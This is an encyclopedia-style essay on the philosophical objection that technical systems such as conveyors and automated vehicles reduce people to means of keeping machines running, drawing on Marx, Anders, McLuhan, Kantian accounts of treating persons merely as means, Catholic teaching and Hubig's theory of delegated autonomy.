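# Instrumentalisation of people by technical systems: the objection that users become means for keeping machines running

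## The objection and where it comes from

Those who object to the instrumentalisation of people by technical systems hold that people can be reduced from setting a machine's purposes to being one of the things that keep it running. They argue that this wrongs people even if the work is safe, the plant efficient and the wage decent. An example is a worker who spends the day beside a conveyor, clearing whatever stops it, so that parcels reach the far end. Unlike the owner of a washing machine, who runs it to get clean clothes, the worker keeps a machine going without deciding what it is for.

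An end is what someone acts for the sake of, and a means is whatever they use to reach it. Clean clothes are an end, and the washing machine and the ten minutes its owner spends cleaning the filter are both means to that end. To set an end is to adopt a purpose as one's own, for reasons one accepts, with the power to revise or drop it. The owner can decide, for example, to wear a shirt for another day before washing it. The worker at the conveyor also has ends, such as a wage, and may have chosen the job carefully. But the worker does not set the end that the conveyor serves, and can do the job well without having any opinion about that end.

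A technical system consists of machines, software, rules and people, linked so that they reliably produce a result. It functions as long as the result keeps coming. Wojewoda (2025), in *The Ethics of Responsibility*, distinguishes this broad sense of technology from narrower ones that cover only tools, skills, or products and procedures. He traces the concern with such systems to the French philosopher Jacques Ellul, who thought that organisations run on technical lines breed mechanical habits in their employees, which the employees dislike and the organisation finds useful. Because the definition includes people, the person who clears the jams is a part of the system as well as someone who works on it. Instrumentalisation is the reduction of a person to a means, and in this case to a means of keeping the system functioning. (The philosopher Andrew Feenberg, whom Wojewoda also discusses,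 uses the word in a different sense, for the way people give artefacts their functions.)

People rarely want a machine to function for its own sake. Kaeser (2004) points out in *Autonome Artefakte* that a device is always a means for someone and a means to something, as when people build ships in order to sail. Likewise, somebody wants the parcels on the conveyor delivered. Anyone who raises the objection therefore has to explain why a worker who serves that person through a machine is in a worse position than one who serves the same person directly.

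### The argument

Stated in full, the objection has three premises and a conclusion:

1. It is wrong to treat a person merely as a means (the status premise).
2. In some technical systems people no longer set the ends but do what the system needs to keep functioning (the role premise).
3. To place a person in that role is to treat that person merely as a means, though the machine has no aims of its own (the attribution premise).
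4. Therefore such arrangements wrong the people in them, even when the system is safe, efficient and pays them.

Wronging people means denying them something they are owed, which can happen without leaving them worse off. That is why the conclusion can include its last clause. None of the premises mentions danger, waste or low pay, so removing these does not affect the argument. A worker who loses a finger or a week's wages can complain without appealing to philosophy. The objection concerns any wrong that remains after the employer has dealt with such complaints.

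Pay might still matter in another way. A defender of the conveyor can say that a fair wage and a freely signed contract already show the worker the regard that a person is owed, so the firm uses the worker as a means but not *merely* as a means. This reply to the attribution premise depends on what "merely" requires, which readers of Immanuel Kant, from whom the phrase comes, still dispute. The role premise can be challenged on factual grounds, since it is partly a claim about particular workplaces. Because that premise is limited to "some" cases, a person can accept the argument without condemning machinery in general.

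The attribution premise is odd because machines such as washing machines and conveyors do not want anything. Samuel Butler played with the idea of people as the servants of machines in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), but most of those who have stated the objection seriously did not think that machines have purposes. They meant various other things when they said that a machine uses a person.

### Marx and the factory

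The classic statement of the role premise is in the chapter on machinery in the first volume of Marx's *Capital* (1867). In handicraft, Marx writes, the worker makes use of a tool, while in the factory "the machine makes use of him" and he becomes the "living appendage" of a lifeless mechanism. Part of his point is about where the movement starts. A craftsman's hand moves the tool, but a mill hand follows a machine driven by a central engine and has to learn, preferably from childhood, to fit his movements to it. The skill passes from the worker's hand to the mechanism, so it hardly matters who the worker is. As proof that mill owners could change their workers at any moment without stopping production, Marx cited the relay system that manufacturers ran between 1848 and 1850.

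Andrew Ure, who praised the factory system in 1835, described it in much the same way as its critics did. In a passage Kaeser quotes, he complained that the more skilful a worker is, the more self-willed and intractable he becomes, and the less fit to be a "component" of a mechanical system. Ure wrote that the manufacturer's aim was to reduce the worker's task to vigilance and dexterity. He was describing a programme and may have exaggerated how far the mills had carried it out.

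Marx found two conflicting descriptions of the factory in Ure. In one, workers of many grades are in charge of a system of machines, which they tend. In the other, the factory itself is in charge, as a vast automaton made up of "mechanical and intellectual organs" that are all subordinate to one moving force. Marx thought that the first description could fit any large-scale use of machinery and that the second fitted its use by capital. He also remarked that workers needed time and experience to stop attacking the machines and start attacking the way owners used them. So although he wrote that the machine uses the worker, in his account it is really the owner who does so, through power that takes the form of machinery.

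Marx was describing what is usually called alienation, in which the things people make and work with become an independent power hostile to them. In his view, workers under capitalist production always serve their instruments instead of using them, because the purpose of production is to enlarge capital, but only the factory makes this inversion a tangible technical fact. Alienation and instrumentalisation usually go together in his account, but alienation is a relation between people and their own work, while instrumentalisation is something that others do to them. A self-employed weaver who has to work to exhaustion to survive in the market may be alienated from his loom even though nobody is using him.

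The chapter gives less support than its reputation suggests to the full objection, with its clause about safety and pay. Most of what Marx reports is heat, dust, injury, fines and starvation, which any decent person would object to without a theory of ends. The best evidence for the full objection is one remark that would apply even in a clean and well-paid mill. Marx wrote that lightening the labour becomes a sort of torture, because the machine does not free the worker from work but takes all the interest out of it.

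Marx's account of the factory workforce also bears on the role premise. He divided the workers into operatives at the machines and attendants, mostly children, who fed them material. Alongside these two groups, a small number of engineers, mechanics and joiners looked after the machinery as a whole and repaired it. He called them "a superior class of workmen", some with a scientific education. Their job was most literally to keep the machinery going, yet Marx complained least about their position. If he was right, maintaining a machine is not degrading in itself, and the role premise has to rest on how little the system leaves a person to decide.

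Blöhbaum (2021), in *Vom Sachsystem der Mittel zum Medium der Arbeit*, a thesis in the philosophy of technology, argues that Marx's account of the mills is of more than historical interest, even though their belts and shafts have gone. He adopts the philosopher Hans-Georg Bensch's view that early mechanical industry is a prototype for the later stages of industrial development. He also cites Christoph Hubig, whose work on autonomy has since refined the role premise, for the judgement that Marx opened up the view of the problem that shapes thinking today.

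### Beyond the factory

In 1956 the German philosopher Günther Anders shifted the idea from the workplace to people's opinion of themselves. His book appeared in full in English only in December 2025, according to Progressive Geographies' *Günther Anders, The Obsolescence of the Human* (2025), though the volume *Prometheanism* had already included its essay on "Promethean shame". RealClearBooks' *The Best Books of 2025* (2025) explains the term as a strange feeling of inadequacy before our own inventions. In Kaeser's summary, people begin to see themselves as one device among others, and a defective one. Anders spoke of a "desertion" to the camp of the devices.

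Anders adds to Marx the idea that people may apply the machine's standard to themselves. The mill hand has to keep up with the machine because the owner says so, and may hate it, whereas the person Anders describes wants to keep up, having taken the machine as the measure of what a human being should be. This complicates any simple test of whether people set their own ends, because someone who sincerely wishes to be as fast and reliable as the equipment has adopted a purpose that suits the equipment. A worker's agreement is then weaker evidence than it looks that the worker's ends are their own. But a person can feel the shame Anders describes with nobody else present, so it is hard to say who wrongs them. Anders supplies a reason to distrust consent more than a case of one person treating another as a means. He did not want to return to a life without artefacts, since he regarded artificiality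 as natural to human beings. A reviewer in Against the Current (2026) notes that readers who once knew him mainly through his teacher Martin Heidegger and his marriage to Hannah Arendt now take him as a theorist in his own right.

Marshall McLuhan, the Canadian media theorist, went further than Anders and applied the idea to every user of every tool. In *Understanding Media* (1964), he wrote that by constantly taking up technologies "we relate ourselves to them as servomechanisms", which are devices that correct their own action by feedback, as power steering does. His examples are the paddler with his canoe, the cowboy with his horse and the executive with his clock (p. 46). He argued that people must serve such things to use them at all. In another passage, he added that earlier technologies required this service only in part, and that electric technology is "total and inclusive". Kuhns's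 *A dictionary of Marshall McLuhan's quotations* includes both passages.

No employer appears in these examples, which shows that a person can serve a device without serving its owner. They still prove less than McLuhan wanted. The paddler corrects the canoe's course at every stroke, and in that sense works for the canoe, but his corrections are a means to crossing the lake, a goal he set and can give up. The executive and the clock are a stronger example, because the executive did not choose the meeting's nine o'clock start and cannot easily ignore it.

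Eduard Kaeser took up that difference forty years later in an essay whose first part is titled "The inversion of man and means". He writes that people used to ask which devices they needed, and now seem close to asking whether the devices still need them. He concedes that McLuhan's way of talking may seem forced. His own example is again the clock, which not only tells people the time but also sets the rhythm of the day and becomes part of how they live. He calls such things normative devices.

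Kaeser's main argument answers a common reply to critics of technology, that anyone who dislikes a device can switch it off. He agrees that they can, but argues that the pattern of behaviour the device created persists, at least for a while. His test is whether a device is still somehow present and active after someone has put it aside. A hammer in the cellar fails this test, but a car passes it for a person who lives in a place built around cars. Following the political theorist Langdon Winner, he adds that people are freest to choose when an innovation is new and few have it. Once it has spread, they cannot do without it, even though nobody forces them to use it. This matters for the objection because the easiest defence of any technical system is that people may leave. If Kaeser is right, anyone who makes that defence has to show what people would lose by leaving, and cannot just point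 to an off switch or a resignation letter.

Elsewhere in the essay, Kaeser says that using a device always includes being used by it, and that we call this second part skill. A fountain pen trains the hand in one way and a keyboard in another. That may be true, but it cannot be what is wrong with the conveyor, because a violinist who has spent twenty years adapting body and attention to the instrument has not been wronged. People can adapt to a device and still decide what to do with it. Kaeser does not condemn the inversion itself. He attacks the belief that it is unstoppable, and he thinks that machines also set people free: now that city dwellers no longer have to walk, they can want to. He worries that people will come to understand a good life only as one that functions well.

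### Catholic social teaching

Popes and Vatican offices have kept the question tied to work. In *Laborem Exercens* (1981), an encyclical on labour, John Paul II granted that in modern industry the machine may seem to do the work while the human being merely supervises it, "making it function and keeping it going in various ways". He insisted that the human being is still the subject of work, meaning the one who acts and can decide about himself. A few lines later, he warned that technology can reduce man to a slave of the machine. The two statements are consistent if the first is about what workers are and the second is about how they can be treated. Treating people as instruments is wrong only because they are not instruments. John Paul II based his claim about what workers are on the belief that God made human beings in his image, so a reader who does not share that belief will need another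 basis for the claim.

John Paul II disagreed with Marx about the cause. He wrote that treating people as instruments of production was the error of early capitalism, but that it can recur wherever people are treated as merely one of the material means of production, whatever the programme or name. It can therefore occur in a state-owned plant as well as a private one. If that is correct, changing who owns a conveyor does not settle whether the person working beside it is wronged, and one has to look at the work itself. The encyclical also sets the image of people as slaves of the machine alongside two other complaints, that machines take away satisfaction and responsibility and that they take away jobs. The objection covers only having to serve a machine, which is a different misfortune from losing a job to one.

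The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial intelligence, says that AI promises to take over dull tasks but often "forces workers to adapt to the speed and demands of machines", when designers should have fitted the machines to the workers. It lists loss of skill, automated surveillance and rigid, repetitive tasks among the effects, and says that the need to keep pace can wear away workers' sense of agency. The passage gives no figures for how often this happens, so it states the role premise without establishing it. It does add the claim that design is a moral matter. Everyone who learns a trade adapts to some equipment, but the note objects to putting the equipment's requirements before the worker's when the designers could have chosen otherwise.

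Leo XIV signed the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, on safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence, on 15 May 2026. The Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) notes that this was the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's 1891 letter on the condition of industrial workers. John Paul II had also looked back to that letter on its ninetieth anniversary, when he wrote about machines and the people who keep them running.

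## What it is to treat a person merely as a means

John Paul II held that workers are not instruments because God made human beings in his image. Kant gave a non-religious reason, which is that people can set ends. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he uses this idea to support a rule that philosophers call the formula of humanity. It requires everyone to use humanity, in themselves and in others, "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means". The status premise comes from the last part of this formula. Kleingeld (2020), in *How to Use Someone ‘Merely as a Means’*, explains that "humanity" here means the capacity to act on rational principles and to set ends independently of inclination. This capacity makes a person more than a means, and according to the role premise, some technical systems leave it idle.

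Kant had no objection to using people. One of his examples is a mason, whom you use to get a house and who uses you to get money. In *What We Could Rationally Will* (2002), Derek Parfit adds the example of a climber who stands on a friend's shoulders. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* (2023), Samuel Kerstein says that one person uses another when she intentionally does something to or with him to reach an end of hers, and intends his presence or participation to help bring it about. An usher who shoves a spectator aside to reach a falling child does not use the spectator, who was only in the way. By this definition, a firm uses a worker it puts beside a conveyor to clear jams, because its plan depends on her doing so. If it later dismisses her because a machine can clear them, it stops using her, though it may treat her badly.

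The difficult word is "merely", which Kant explains only briefly. He imagines a man who borrows money and promises to repay it, knowing that he never will. The lender, Kant writes, "cannot possibly assent" to this way of acting towards him and so cannot contain the end of the action in himself. Kant adds that attacks on people's freedom and property show the same fault more clearly. He thought that using someone merely as a means is always wrong, but not that it is the only wrong. A person who shows contempt for others, or who never helps anyone in need, is not using them but still fails to treat them as ends.

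### The main readings

Onora O'Neill starts from the lender's inability to consent. On her reading, A uses B merely as a means if B cannot consent to the use, and B can consent only if B could prevent it by refusing. A repairman who lies about what is wrong with a refrigerator gives the customer no chance to refuse, because she does not know what he is really doing. A mugger's victim cannot prevent the robbery by refusing, because the mugger will take the money anyway.

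Parfit objects that consent can be impossible for innocent reasons, as when surgeons save the life of an unconscious patient. Kleingeld answers some of these cases by pointing out that Kant wrote "use", which two influential English translators changed to "treat". A passer-by who resuscitates a collapsed jogger simply to save her life is helping her, not using her as a means. But other cases do involve use. Suppose you lie to a witness to a crime, knowing that she will repeat the lie to the criminal and that he would otherwise kill her. She cannot consent, because the plan would fail if she knew about it, but it would be odd to say that you used her merely as a means.

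Kant's remark about containing the end suggests a different condition, that A uses B merely as a means if B cannot share A's end. Christine Korsgaard holds that B cannot share the end when A's conduct prevents B from choosing whether to contribute to it. This condition seems too broad. Lost hikers who secretly follow a stranger down a mountain prevent him from choosing whether to help them, but few people would say that they wrong him.

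On a stricter version, B cannot share A's end if it would be irrational for B to pursue it, because it would defeat something B wants and would not give up. A patient who intends to attend his daughter's wedding cannot share a surgeon's end of removing his heart to give to someone else. The relevant end is the one A pursues directly by using B, since a swindler's ultimate aim might be to cure cancer, which his victim could share. Fair competition is a problem for this version, because two players who each want to finish the year as the top player cannot share that end, though neither wrongs the other by trying to win.

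Kerstein's revisions address cases of this kind. If you lie to your sister-in-law to protect a surprise party, you use her in a way that she cannot refuse, but Kerstein suggests that this may not count as merely using her because she can share the aim. He also separates what is true of the person used from what the user can reasonably believe. A condition along these lines would be that A uses B merely as a means if A can reasonably believe that B can neither prevent the use by refusing nor share its immediate end. Kerstein also drops Kant's claim that using someone merely as a means is always wrong. He holds that there is always a strong moral reason against it, which other reasons can outweigh. A review of his 2013 book *How to Treat Persons* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls this a major departure from Kant and criticises Kerstein's principles as too cumbersome for people to apply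 when they are deciding what to do.

Parfit takes "merely" more literally. On his reading, A uses B merely as a means if no moral belief or concern for B seriously limits what A would be willing to do to B. In the 1930s, bandits held up his mother's boat on a Chinese river. Their principles allowed them to take only half of anyone's property, so they let her choose which of her two rings to give up. Parfit thinks they robbed her without treating her merely as a means. People can also treat someone well and still use them merely as a means, as when they are kind to a rich aunt only to inherit her money.

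Parfit's reading does not fit Kant's own example. A swindler who would not murder the lender's family has some regard for the lender, but Kant still says that he uses the lender merely as a means. Parfit also thinks that regard for others can consist in treating them only in ways to which they could rationally consent. On this view, a surgeon could kill a healthy patient to save five others without using him merely as a means, if the patient could have had sufficient reason to agree. As Kerstein points out, this might be so even if the patient were begging for his life.

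Kleingeld considers both actual consent and the reasoning of the person who uses another. On her reading, A uses B merely as a means if A uses B without making this use conditional, as a matter of moral principle, on B's genuine consent. She imagines a genocidal dictator who forces people into dangerous medical experiments. One victim approves because the experiments may benefit humanity. The dictator still uses him merely as a means, because the dictator would have gone ahead without his approval.

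### The gangster and the worker

Parfit tested his reading on the case of a gangster who regards most people as tools. When the gangster buys a cup of coffee, he treats the seller as he would a vending machine. He would steal from the seller if it were worth the trouble, just as he would smash the machine, but this time he pays. He can be compared with a firm that employs a worker to clear jams on a conveyor. The firm pays her well, her contract lets her leave, and nobody has lied to her about the job.

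| Reading | The gangster buys coffee | The worker clears jams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| O'Neill: B cannot refuse | Not merely as a means, unless he would take the coffee anyway | Not merely as a means, since she can resign |
| B cannot share the end | Not merely as a means, since the seller wants the sale too | Not merely as a means, since a moving conveyor defeats nothing she wants |
| Kerstein: both, as far as A can reasonably believe | Not merely as a means, if he has reason to think the seller is free to refuse or happy to sell | Not merely as a means, for the same reason |
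| Parfit: A has no regard for B | Merely as a means, though paying is not wrong | Depends on what her managers would do to her if it paid |
| Kleingeld: use not conditional on consent | Merely as a means, though paying is permissible | Depends on whether the firm insists on her consent from principle or only because it has to |

O'Neill disagrees with Parfit and Kleingeld about the gangster mostly because her condition concerns the seller's position, which is fine, while they consider what the gangster is thinking. Parfit concludes that the ban on treating people merely as means should apply to attitudes and not to acts. Kleingeld keeps the ban but, like Kant, separates the outward act from the reasoning behind it. The gangster does the right thing on a bad principle, as does Kant's shopkeeper, who charges children a fair price only because it is good for business.

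None of the readings plainly implies that the firm uses the worker merely as a means. If the test is her position, her good contract settles the question in the firm's favour. If the test is the firm's attitude, two workers could do identical jobs for identical pay and only one would have a complaint. Neither result fits the objection that the role itself wrongs the person in it. The end-sharing condition comes closest to the objector's concern, but it requires only that the worker *could* adopt the firm's end, which she could do even if nobody ever asked her opinion of it.

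An objector therefore has to add something. One option is an account that Kerstein attributes to Melissa Fahmy, in which A uses B merely as a means if the use violates a duty A owes B. The firm would then be at fault if it owed its workers some say in what they work for, but the objector would have to show that it owes them this. Alternatively, the objector could follow Allen Wood, another Kant scholar, who argues that people make far too much of the words "merely as a means" and that the formula really requires us to treat people as ends. The objector could then say that the firm fails to do this, even though its use of the worker passes all the tests above. That would change the status premise, and the objector would need to explain what treating a worker as an end involves.

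### Consent and pay

A defender of the firm will say that the worker's agreement to the job settles the matter. *Surrogate consent to non-beneficial research*, an article on medical ethics, similarly holds that people who take part in research knowingly, without coercion and not from a submissive position, use *themselves* as means to others' ends, so nobody instrumentalises them in any morally interesting sense. Pay helps explain why someone would agree. The legal philosopher Alec Walen notes that people normally let others use them in exchange for something they value.

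Kant would mostly have been on the defender's side. According to a student's notes from his lectures on natural law, he said that a servant under contract must be an end too and "must also will it". He later wrote that an employer can make direct use of a servant under such a contract without violating the servant's standing as a person. The servant keeps the right to end the contract. (Kant also classed servants with children and domestic animals as dependants of the household, so he is not a reliable guide to good working conditions.)

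This defence depends far more on consent than on pay. A slave owner who lets his slaves rest in the midday heat gives them something they want but still uses them merely as means, because the decision is entirely his. The same is true if the benefit is large. Kerstein discusses a rich man who offers to pay for a poor woman's children to attend excellent schools if she becomes his personal slave. Many people think he would be using her merely as a means even if she understood and accepted the offer.

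The most familiar reply to the defence from consent is that workers have no real alternative. This is a weak objection to their consent, because desperate people can still consent. *Exploitation, Criminalization, and Pecuniary Trade in the Organs of Living People* makes this point about kidney sales, where the buyer may be as desperate as the seller, and adds that only agents, not circumstances, can coerce or exploit people. The reply is stronger as a claim about fairness. The rich man did not make the woman poor, but he takes advantage of her poverty even though her consent is valid. The case against an employer would be stronger if it had removed the alternatives, say by buying every other depot in the district. The worker with good pay and a contract she can leave has neither complaint, unless leaving would make her much worse off than the contract suggests. Kaeser made a similar point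 about people who can switch a device off but can no longer live without it.

A better reply appeals to purposes that the firm has not disclosed. Kleingeld says that people can genuinely consent only if they know which end they will serve, how they will be used and what this will require of them. Suppose cameras above the conveyor record how the worker frees each parcel, because the firm wants to build a machine that can do her job. She agreed to clear jams, not to this. She had no chance to refuse the recording, and if she wants to keep her job she cannot share its immediate end either. So on both O'Neill's reading and the end-sharing reading the firm now uses her merely as a means, although her pay, hours and hand movements have not changed. The reply is limited, though, because the firm could meet it by telling her about the cameras and letting her decline.

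It is harder to settle how much she agreed to. For Kleingeld, people consent to a particular use, not to the employer's general principles. An applicant may approve of a firm that offers everyone fair terms and still not want to work there. But an employment contract usually covers a range of tasks, and Kleingeld leaves open whether consent to a general policy covers every application of it. If the firm speeds up the conveyor, shortens the pauses and lets software choose which jam the worker clears next, it is unclear whether she has consented to the new job. She signed a contract to clear jams and still turns up for work, but that is poor evidence of consent if resigning would leave her much worse off.

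Other writers doubt that consent can ever be enough. Kahn (2024), in *Consent and the Mere Means Principle*, argues that no reading based on consent captures what Kant meant. He rejects Parfit's version, which relies on rational consent, because Kant never argues from benefits and burdens in the way it requires. Against readings based on actual or possible consent, he points out that Kant thought people can use themselves merely as means. A servile person may agree to be a mere means to someone else's ends, and Kant would regard the agreement as part of the problem. *The Normative Power of Consent and Limits on Research Risks* reaches a similar conclusion without relying on Kant, arguing that torturing or enslaving people disrespects them even if they agree, because respect for people includes taking their important interests seriously as well as letting them decide.

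These arguments are convincing about slavery, but Kleingeld's reading explains how a job differs. Anyone who takes a slave, even a willing one, has to adopt the principle of using that person whether or not the consent lasts, while an employer whose workers can resign does not. To extend the argument about servility to work on the conveyor, an objector would have to show that the work makes people servile or that only servile people accept it. Anders's remarks about people who want to be as reliable as their equipment offer some support for this, but they are not evidence about workers in general.

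### The view that only harm matters

Some philosophers would say that all this is irrelevant, because acts are wrong only because of the harm they do. Parfit comes close to this view. He imagines that the gangster can save his own child from a malfunctioning machine only by bruising a stranger's leg without her consent. The gangster regards the stranger as a mere tool, but he does nothing wrong, because saving a child's life justifies causing mild pain. Parfit concludes that we should judge such acts by what he calls the Harm Principle, under which it is wrong to harm people without their consent unless this is the only way to achieve some good aim and the harm is not out of proportion to that aim. This principle does not make the firm's treatment of the worker wrong if the work does not harm her.

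A consequentialist goes further than Parfit and judges acts only by how good or bad their results are. Even some philosophers who accept a ban on using people merely as means connect it closely to harm. Walen reports that Victor Tadros treats the ban as a sort of "multiplier" on the significance of the harm to a person used for the welfare of others. This would weaken the objection, because a multiplier has no effect when the harm is zero.

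Kerstein describes a salesman who asks his office manager for the latest sales leads and threatens to tell their colleagues that she is a lesbian if she refuses. The colleagues already know, she takes the threat as a bad joke, and she gives him the leads because company policy entitles him to them. Many people would say that he has wronged her even though he has not harmed her. Others, including Thomas Scanlon, would say that he has only shown a bad attitude. If Scanlon is right, the objection would have to be about what managers think of their workers, and managers could answer it by changing their attitude without changing the conveyor.

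A consequentialist can also count having no say over the purpose of one's work as a harm in itself. This accepts most of the objection but allows benefits to outweigh the wrong. Kerstein's revised ban has a similar result. That may not matter much for the conveyor, because the examples that make an absolute ban look implausible involve saving a million lives, not delivering a parcel a day earlier.

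Consequentialists also object to the phrase "mere means" itself. Philosophy News' *Tendentious Terminology in Ethics* argues that their opponents give the phrase a special sense and then use it against them. The objection is fair if the phrase has Parfit's literal sense, since someone who counts the worker's welfare equally with everyone else's does not regard her as a mere tool. It is weaker against O'Neill or Kleingeld, who define the phrase and take their conditions from Kant's text.

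### Other ways of treating a person as a thing

In her 1995 article "Objectification", the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum lists seven ways of treating a person as a thing. The first is instrumentality, which means treating the person as a tool for one's purposes. The others are denying their autonomy, treating them as inert, treating them as interchangeable with other things (fungibility), treating them as something one may break or damage (violability), treating them as property, and ignoring their experiences and feelings.

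The items on this list often occur together, but they need not. Parents deny a small child's autonomy in many matters without using the child for anything. A firm that rotates its staff between conveyors treats them as interchangeable, as Marx's mill owners did, while the one engineer who understands the sorting software may be irreplaceable and still matter to the firm only as a way of keeping it running. A manager can also sincerely care how a worker feels, and send her home when she is tired, without giving her any say in what she does. The objection to instrumentalisation therefore does not apply to everything on the list, and evidence that workers are bored or easy to replace does not establish it.

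*Human Dignity as a Component of a Long-Lasting and Widespread Conceptual Construct* makes a similar distinction about bans in ethics and law. It uses slavery as the standard example of instrumentalisation and torture as the standard example of degrading treatment. It classes instrumentalisation as a kind of degrading treatment that is often much harder to detect. The conveyor example fits this description, since a visitor would see nothing wrong.

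### The object formula in German law

German constitutional law includes a rule that resembles the status premise. Article 1 of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, declares human dignity inviolable and obliges all state authority to respect and protect it. To decide whether the state has violated someone's dignity, the Federal Constitutional Court considers whether the state has treated that person as a mere object. This test, known as the object formula, goes back to the jurist Günter Dürig, who stated it in Kantian terms in the 1950s.

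The Court applied the formula in its judgment of 15 February 2006 on the Aviation Security Act. The Act allowed the armed forces to shoot down a plane if this was the only way to stop someone from using it to kill people. The Court struck down this power, holding that the state would be treating innocent passengers and crew as mere objects of an operation to save other people. It dismissed as unrealistic the idea that people who board a plane tacitly consent to this. It also rejected the argument that hostages on a hijacked plane have become part of a weapon and must accept being treated as such. The Court saw no violation of dignity in shooting down a plane with only the attackers on board, because they were responsible for the danger.

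The Court's object formula is broader than a ban on using people merely as means, because it also covers cases in which the state disregards people without using them. The state would not be using the passengers in Kerstein's sense, because their presence would not help stop the plane. They would be in the way, like the spectator whom the usher pushes aside. The argument about the weapon is also relevant to technical systems. The worker can accurately be described as part of the conveyor system, just as the passengers can accurately be described as inside the plane that the hijackers want to crash, but neither description reduces what others owe them.

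The formula binds the state and not private firms, so the worker could not simply sue her employer for violating Article 1. It affects firms indirectly because the state must protect dignity as well as respect it. Parliament must provide some protection against serious violations by private parties, and civil courts interpret broad legal standards, such as good faith, in light of constitutional rights. This does little for someone whose only complaint is that she has no say in what her work is for. Human rights law prohibits slavery and servitude absolutely, which *Enslaving Minds* explains by their inherently exploitative nature, but the prohibition does not cover a worker who can resign from a well-paid job.

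## Who sets the ends when people work with machines

If the well-paid worker at the conveyor has a complaint, it must come from the role itself. The role premise combines two conditions, that people no longer set the ends and that they do what the system needs, but either can occur without the other. One person may spend hours every day looking after a machine that serves her own purposes, while another has no say over a machine's purpose and does no work for it.

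The German philosopher Christoph Hubig draws several distinctions that help to test the premise. Engineers often call a device autonomous if it runs without anyone steering it. In *Die Kunst des Möglichen III* (2015), Hubig goes back to Kant and to the literal meaning of the word, which is giving oneself a law. A person acts autonomously if she accepts the rule she acts under as binding, rather than merely knowing what it is. She can adopt a rule from someone else, so long as she is free to reject it and understands herself as the one who accepts or rejects it. Hubig thinks that no machine meets this last condition, even if it stores rules and has some model of itself.

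His definition rules out a crude version of the role premise, namely that people stop setting ends whenever they work for an end someone else thought of. A nurse can make a hospital's purpose her own even though others set it before she joined.

Hubig divides autonomy into three levels: setting ends, choosing a strategy and choosing the operative means. A person sets ends by accepting or rejecting the rules that fix the highest aims of what she does. She chooses a strategy when she decides how best to achieve a given purpose, and operative means when she picks the particular step to take. In Hubig's example of a car about to crash, the possible strategies are to avoid the collision, soften it or steer into a less harmful one, while braking and swerving are means. People can delegate the choice of strategy and means to a machine or to another person. Hubig holds that nobody can delegate the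 setting of ends to a machine, because a machine cannot recognise a rule.

### Tools, machines and systems

Hubig also describes three relations people can have to technology: using a tool, operating a machine and acting within a system. These are idealised descriptions of what users think they are doing, and real devices often mix them. Suzana Alpsancar applies them to driving in her chapter in Andreas, Kasprowicz and Rieger's *Unterwachen und Schlafen* (2018).

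Someone who uses a tool, such as a carpenter's plane, gets immediate feedback and can adjust what she is doing at any moment. A driver who steers, brakes and accelerates by hand and foot uses her car in this way. She decides whether to visit her brother, how to drive there and when to brake, so the choices at all three levels are hers. She may control these choices slightly less than she thinks. Hubig mentions that the pedals' resistance can be simulated electronically, and that a stability system may take over in a skid while the driver still believes she is handling a tool.

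Operating a machine means starting a fixed process and finding out afterwards whether it worked, as with a washing machine. A parking assistant makes driving more like this. The driver chooses a space, and the assistant plans and carries out the manoeuvre. Alpsancar points out that the driver cannot steer the process while it is running, although turning the wheel may switch the assistant off. Hubig warns that operators can lose track of the conditions a machine depends on. In one of his examples, a deadly Airbus landing at Warsaw, the pilots could not activate reverse thrust because the sensors registered that the wheels were not turning. The pilots lost control of a means they badly needed, but this was not instrumentalisation, because their end was still to stop the plane and nobody had replaced it with another.

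People who act within a system rely on it to adapt to the circumstances. Hubig writes that they come to see themselves as variables of the system, and that their only remaining contribution is to fit its requirements as well as they can so that they receive its benefits. This is the part of his account closest to the role premise. Alpsancar gives the example of a self-driving Google prototype whose interface did not let people choose whether to travel as pilot, supervisor or passenger. She adds that a networked car may exchange data with other vehicles, manufacturers and insurers without the traveller seeing any sign of it.

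Even so, the traveller still sets ends. If she can name the destination, change it on the way and get out when she likes, she is in much the same position as someone in a taxi. She no longer chooses the strategy or the means, and she has no say in how she and the car divide the work, but the car is still taking her to her brother's. She also does nothing to keep it running. But if an insurer uses records of her journeys to set its prices, her travelling also serves an end that she did not set and may not know about. The same was true of the worker's labour when the firm secretly filmed how she cleared jams.

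### When delegation takes the end away

The sociologist Ingo Schulz-Schaeffer, writing in Hirsch-Kreinsen and Karačić's collection *Autonome Systeme und Arbeit* (2019), uses filter coffee to explain why delegation normally does not change people's ends. Someone who makes coffee by hand boils the water and pours it over the grounds a little at a time. A coffee machine takes over these steps at the point where the person would have performed them. The machine now regulates the pouring, but the purpose of the steps is still to make coffee. Schulz-Schaeffer also distinguishes steering a process, which means keeping it to a plan, from having it under control, which means seeing whether it departs from the plan and being able to step in if it does. A driver using a parking assistant, for example, has given up steering but kept control.

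He adds, however, that ends can shift slightly even when the delegation is harmless. Designers make devices for typical actions with typical goals, and anyone who uses a device has to bring their own goal somewhat into line with the typical one. A walker who drinks from a spring with his hands can shape them to fit a narrow crack in the rock, whereas a bowl has only one shape. Few owners of coffee machines notice that they make this kind of adjustment.

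A driver, then, sets the end for exactly as long as her accepting or rejecting it affects what the car does, no matter who turns the wheel.

The simplest way to reach that point is for someone else to set the destination. Suppose a delivery company sends a self-driving van to its next stop with a person inside to unload it. The company, not that person, delegated the driving, and delegation preserves only the position of whoever delegates. This is easy to miss in Hubig's own essay in Hirsch-Kreinsen and Karačić's collection, where he counts choosing purposes under a general aim as part of strategy. His example is a system that runs an entire plant and reorders jobs to account for deliveries, impending breakdowns and how much the workers can bear. The managers remain autonomous in his sense because they set the general aim. But the distinction between strategy and ends guarantees nothing to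 the workers, whose limits enter the calculation alongside the supply of parts.

Choosing a strategy can also mean choosing an end. Steering into the less harmful of two collisions requires a view about whose injuries matter and how much, and a driver who does not know which view the software is built on has not accepted it. Hubig says that people cannot delegate the justification of such values, and that those who delegate must take account of the values of everyone affected. This assigns the duty to the right people, but it does not help a driver who never learns that the manufacturer has made the choice for her.

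A user may also be unable to take back what she has delegated. Like Kaeser, Hubig worries about technology that people can no longer do without. In his view, people can always refuse what a system requires, but only by giving up its benefits or accepting sanctions. Whether a user still sets the end depends on how much she would have to give up by refusing, so there is no sharp line.

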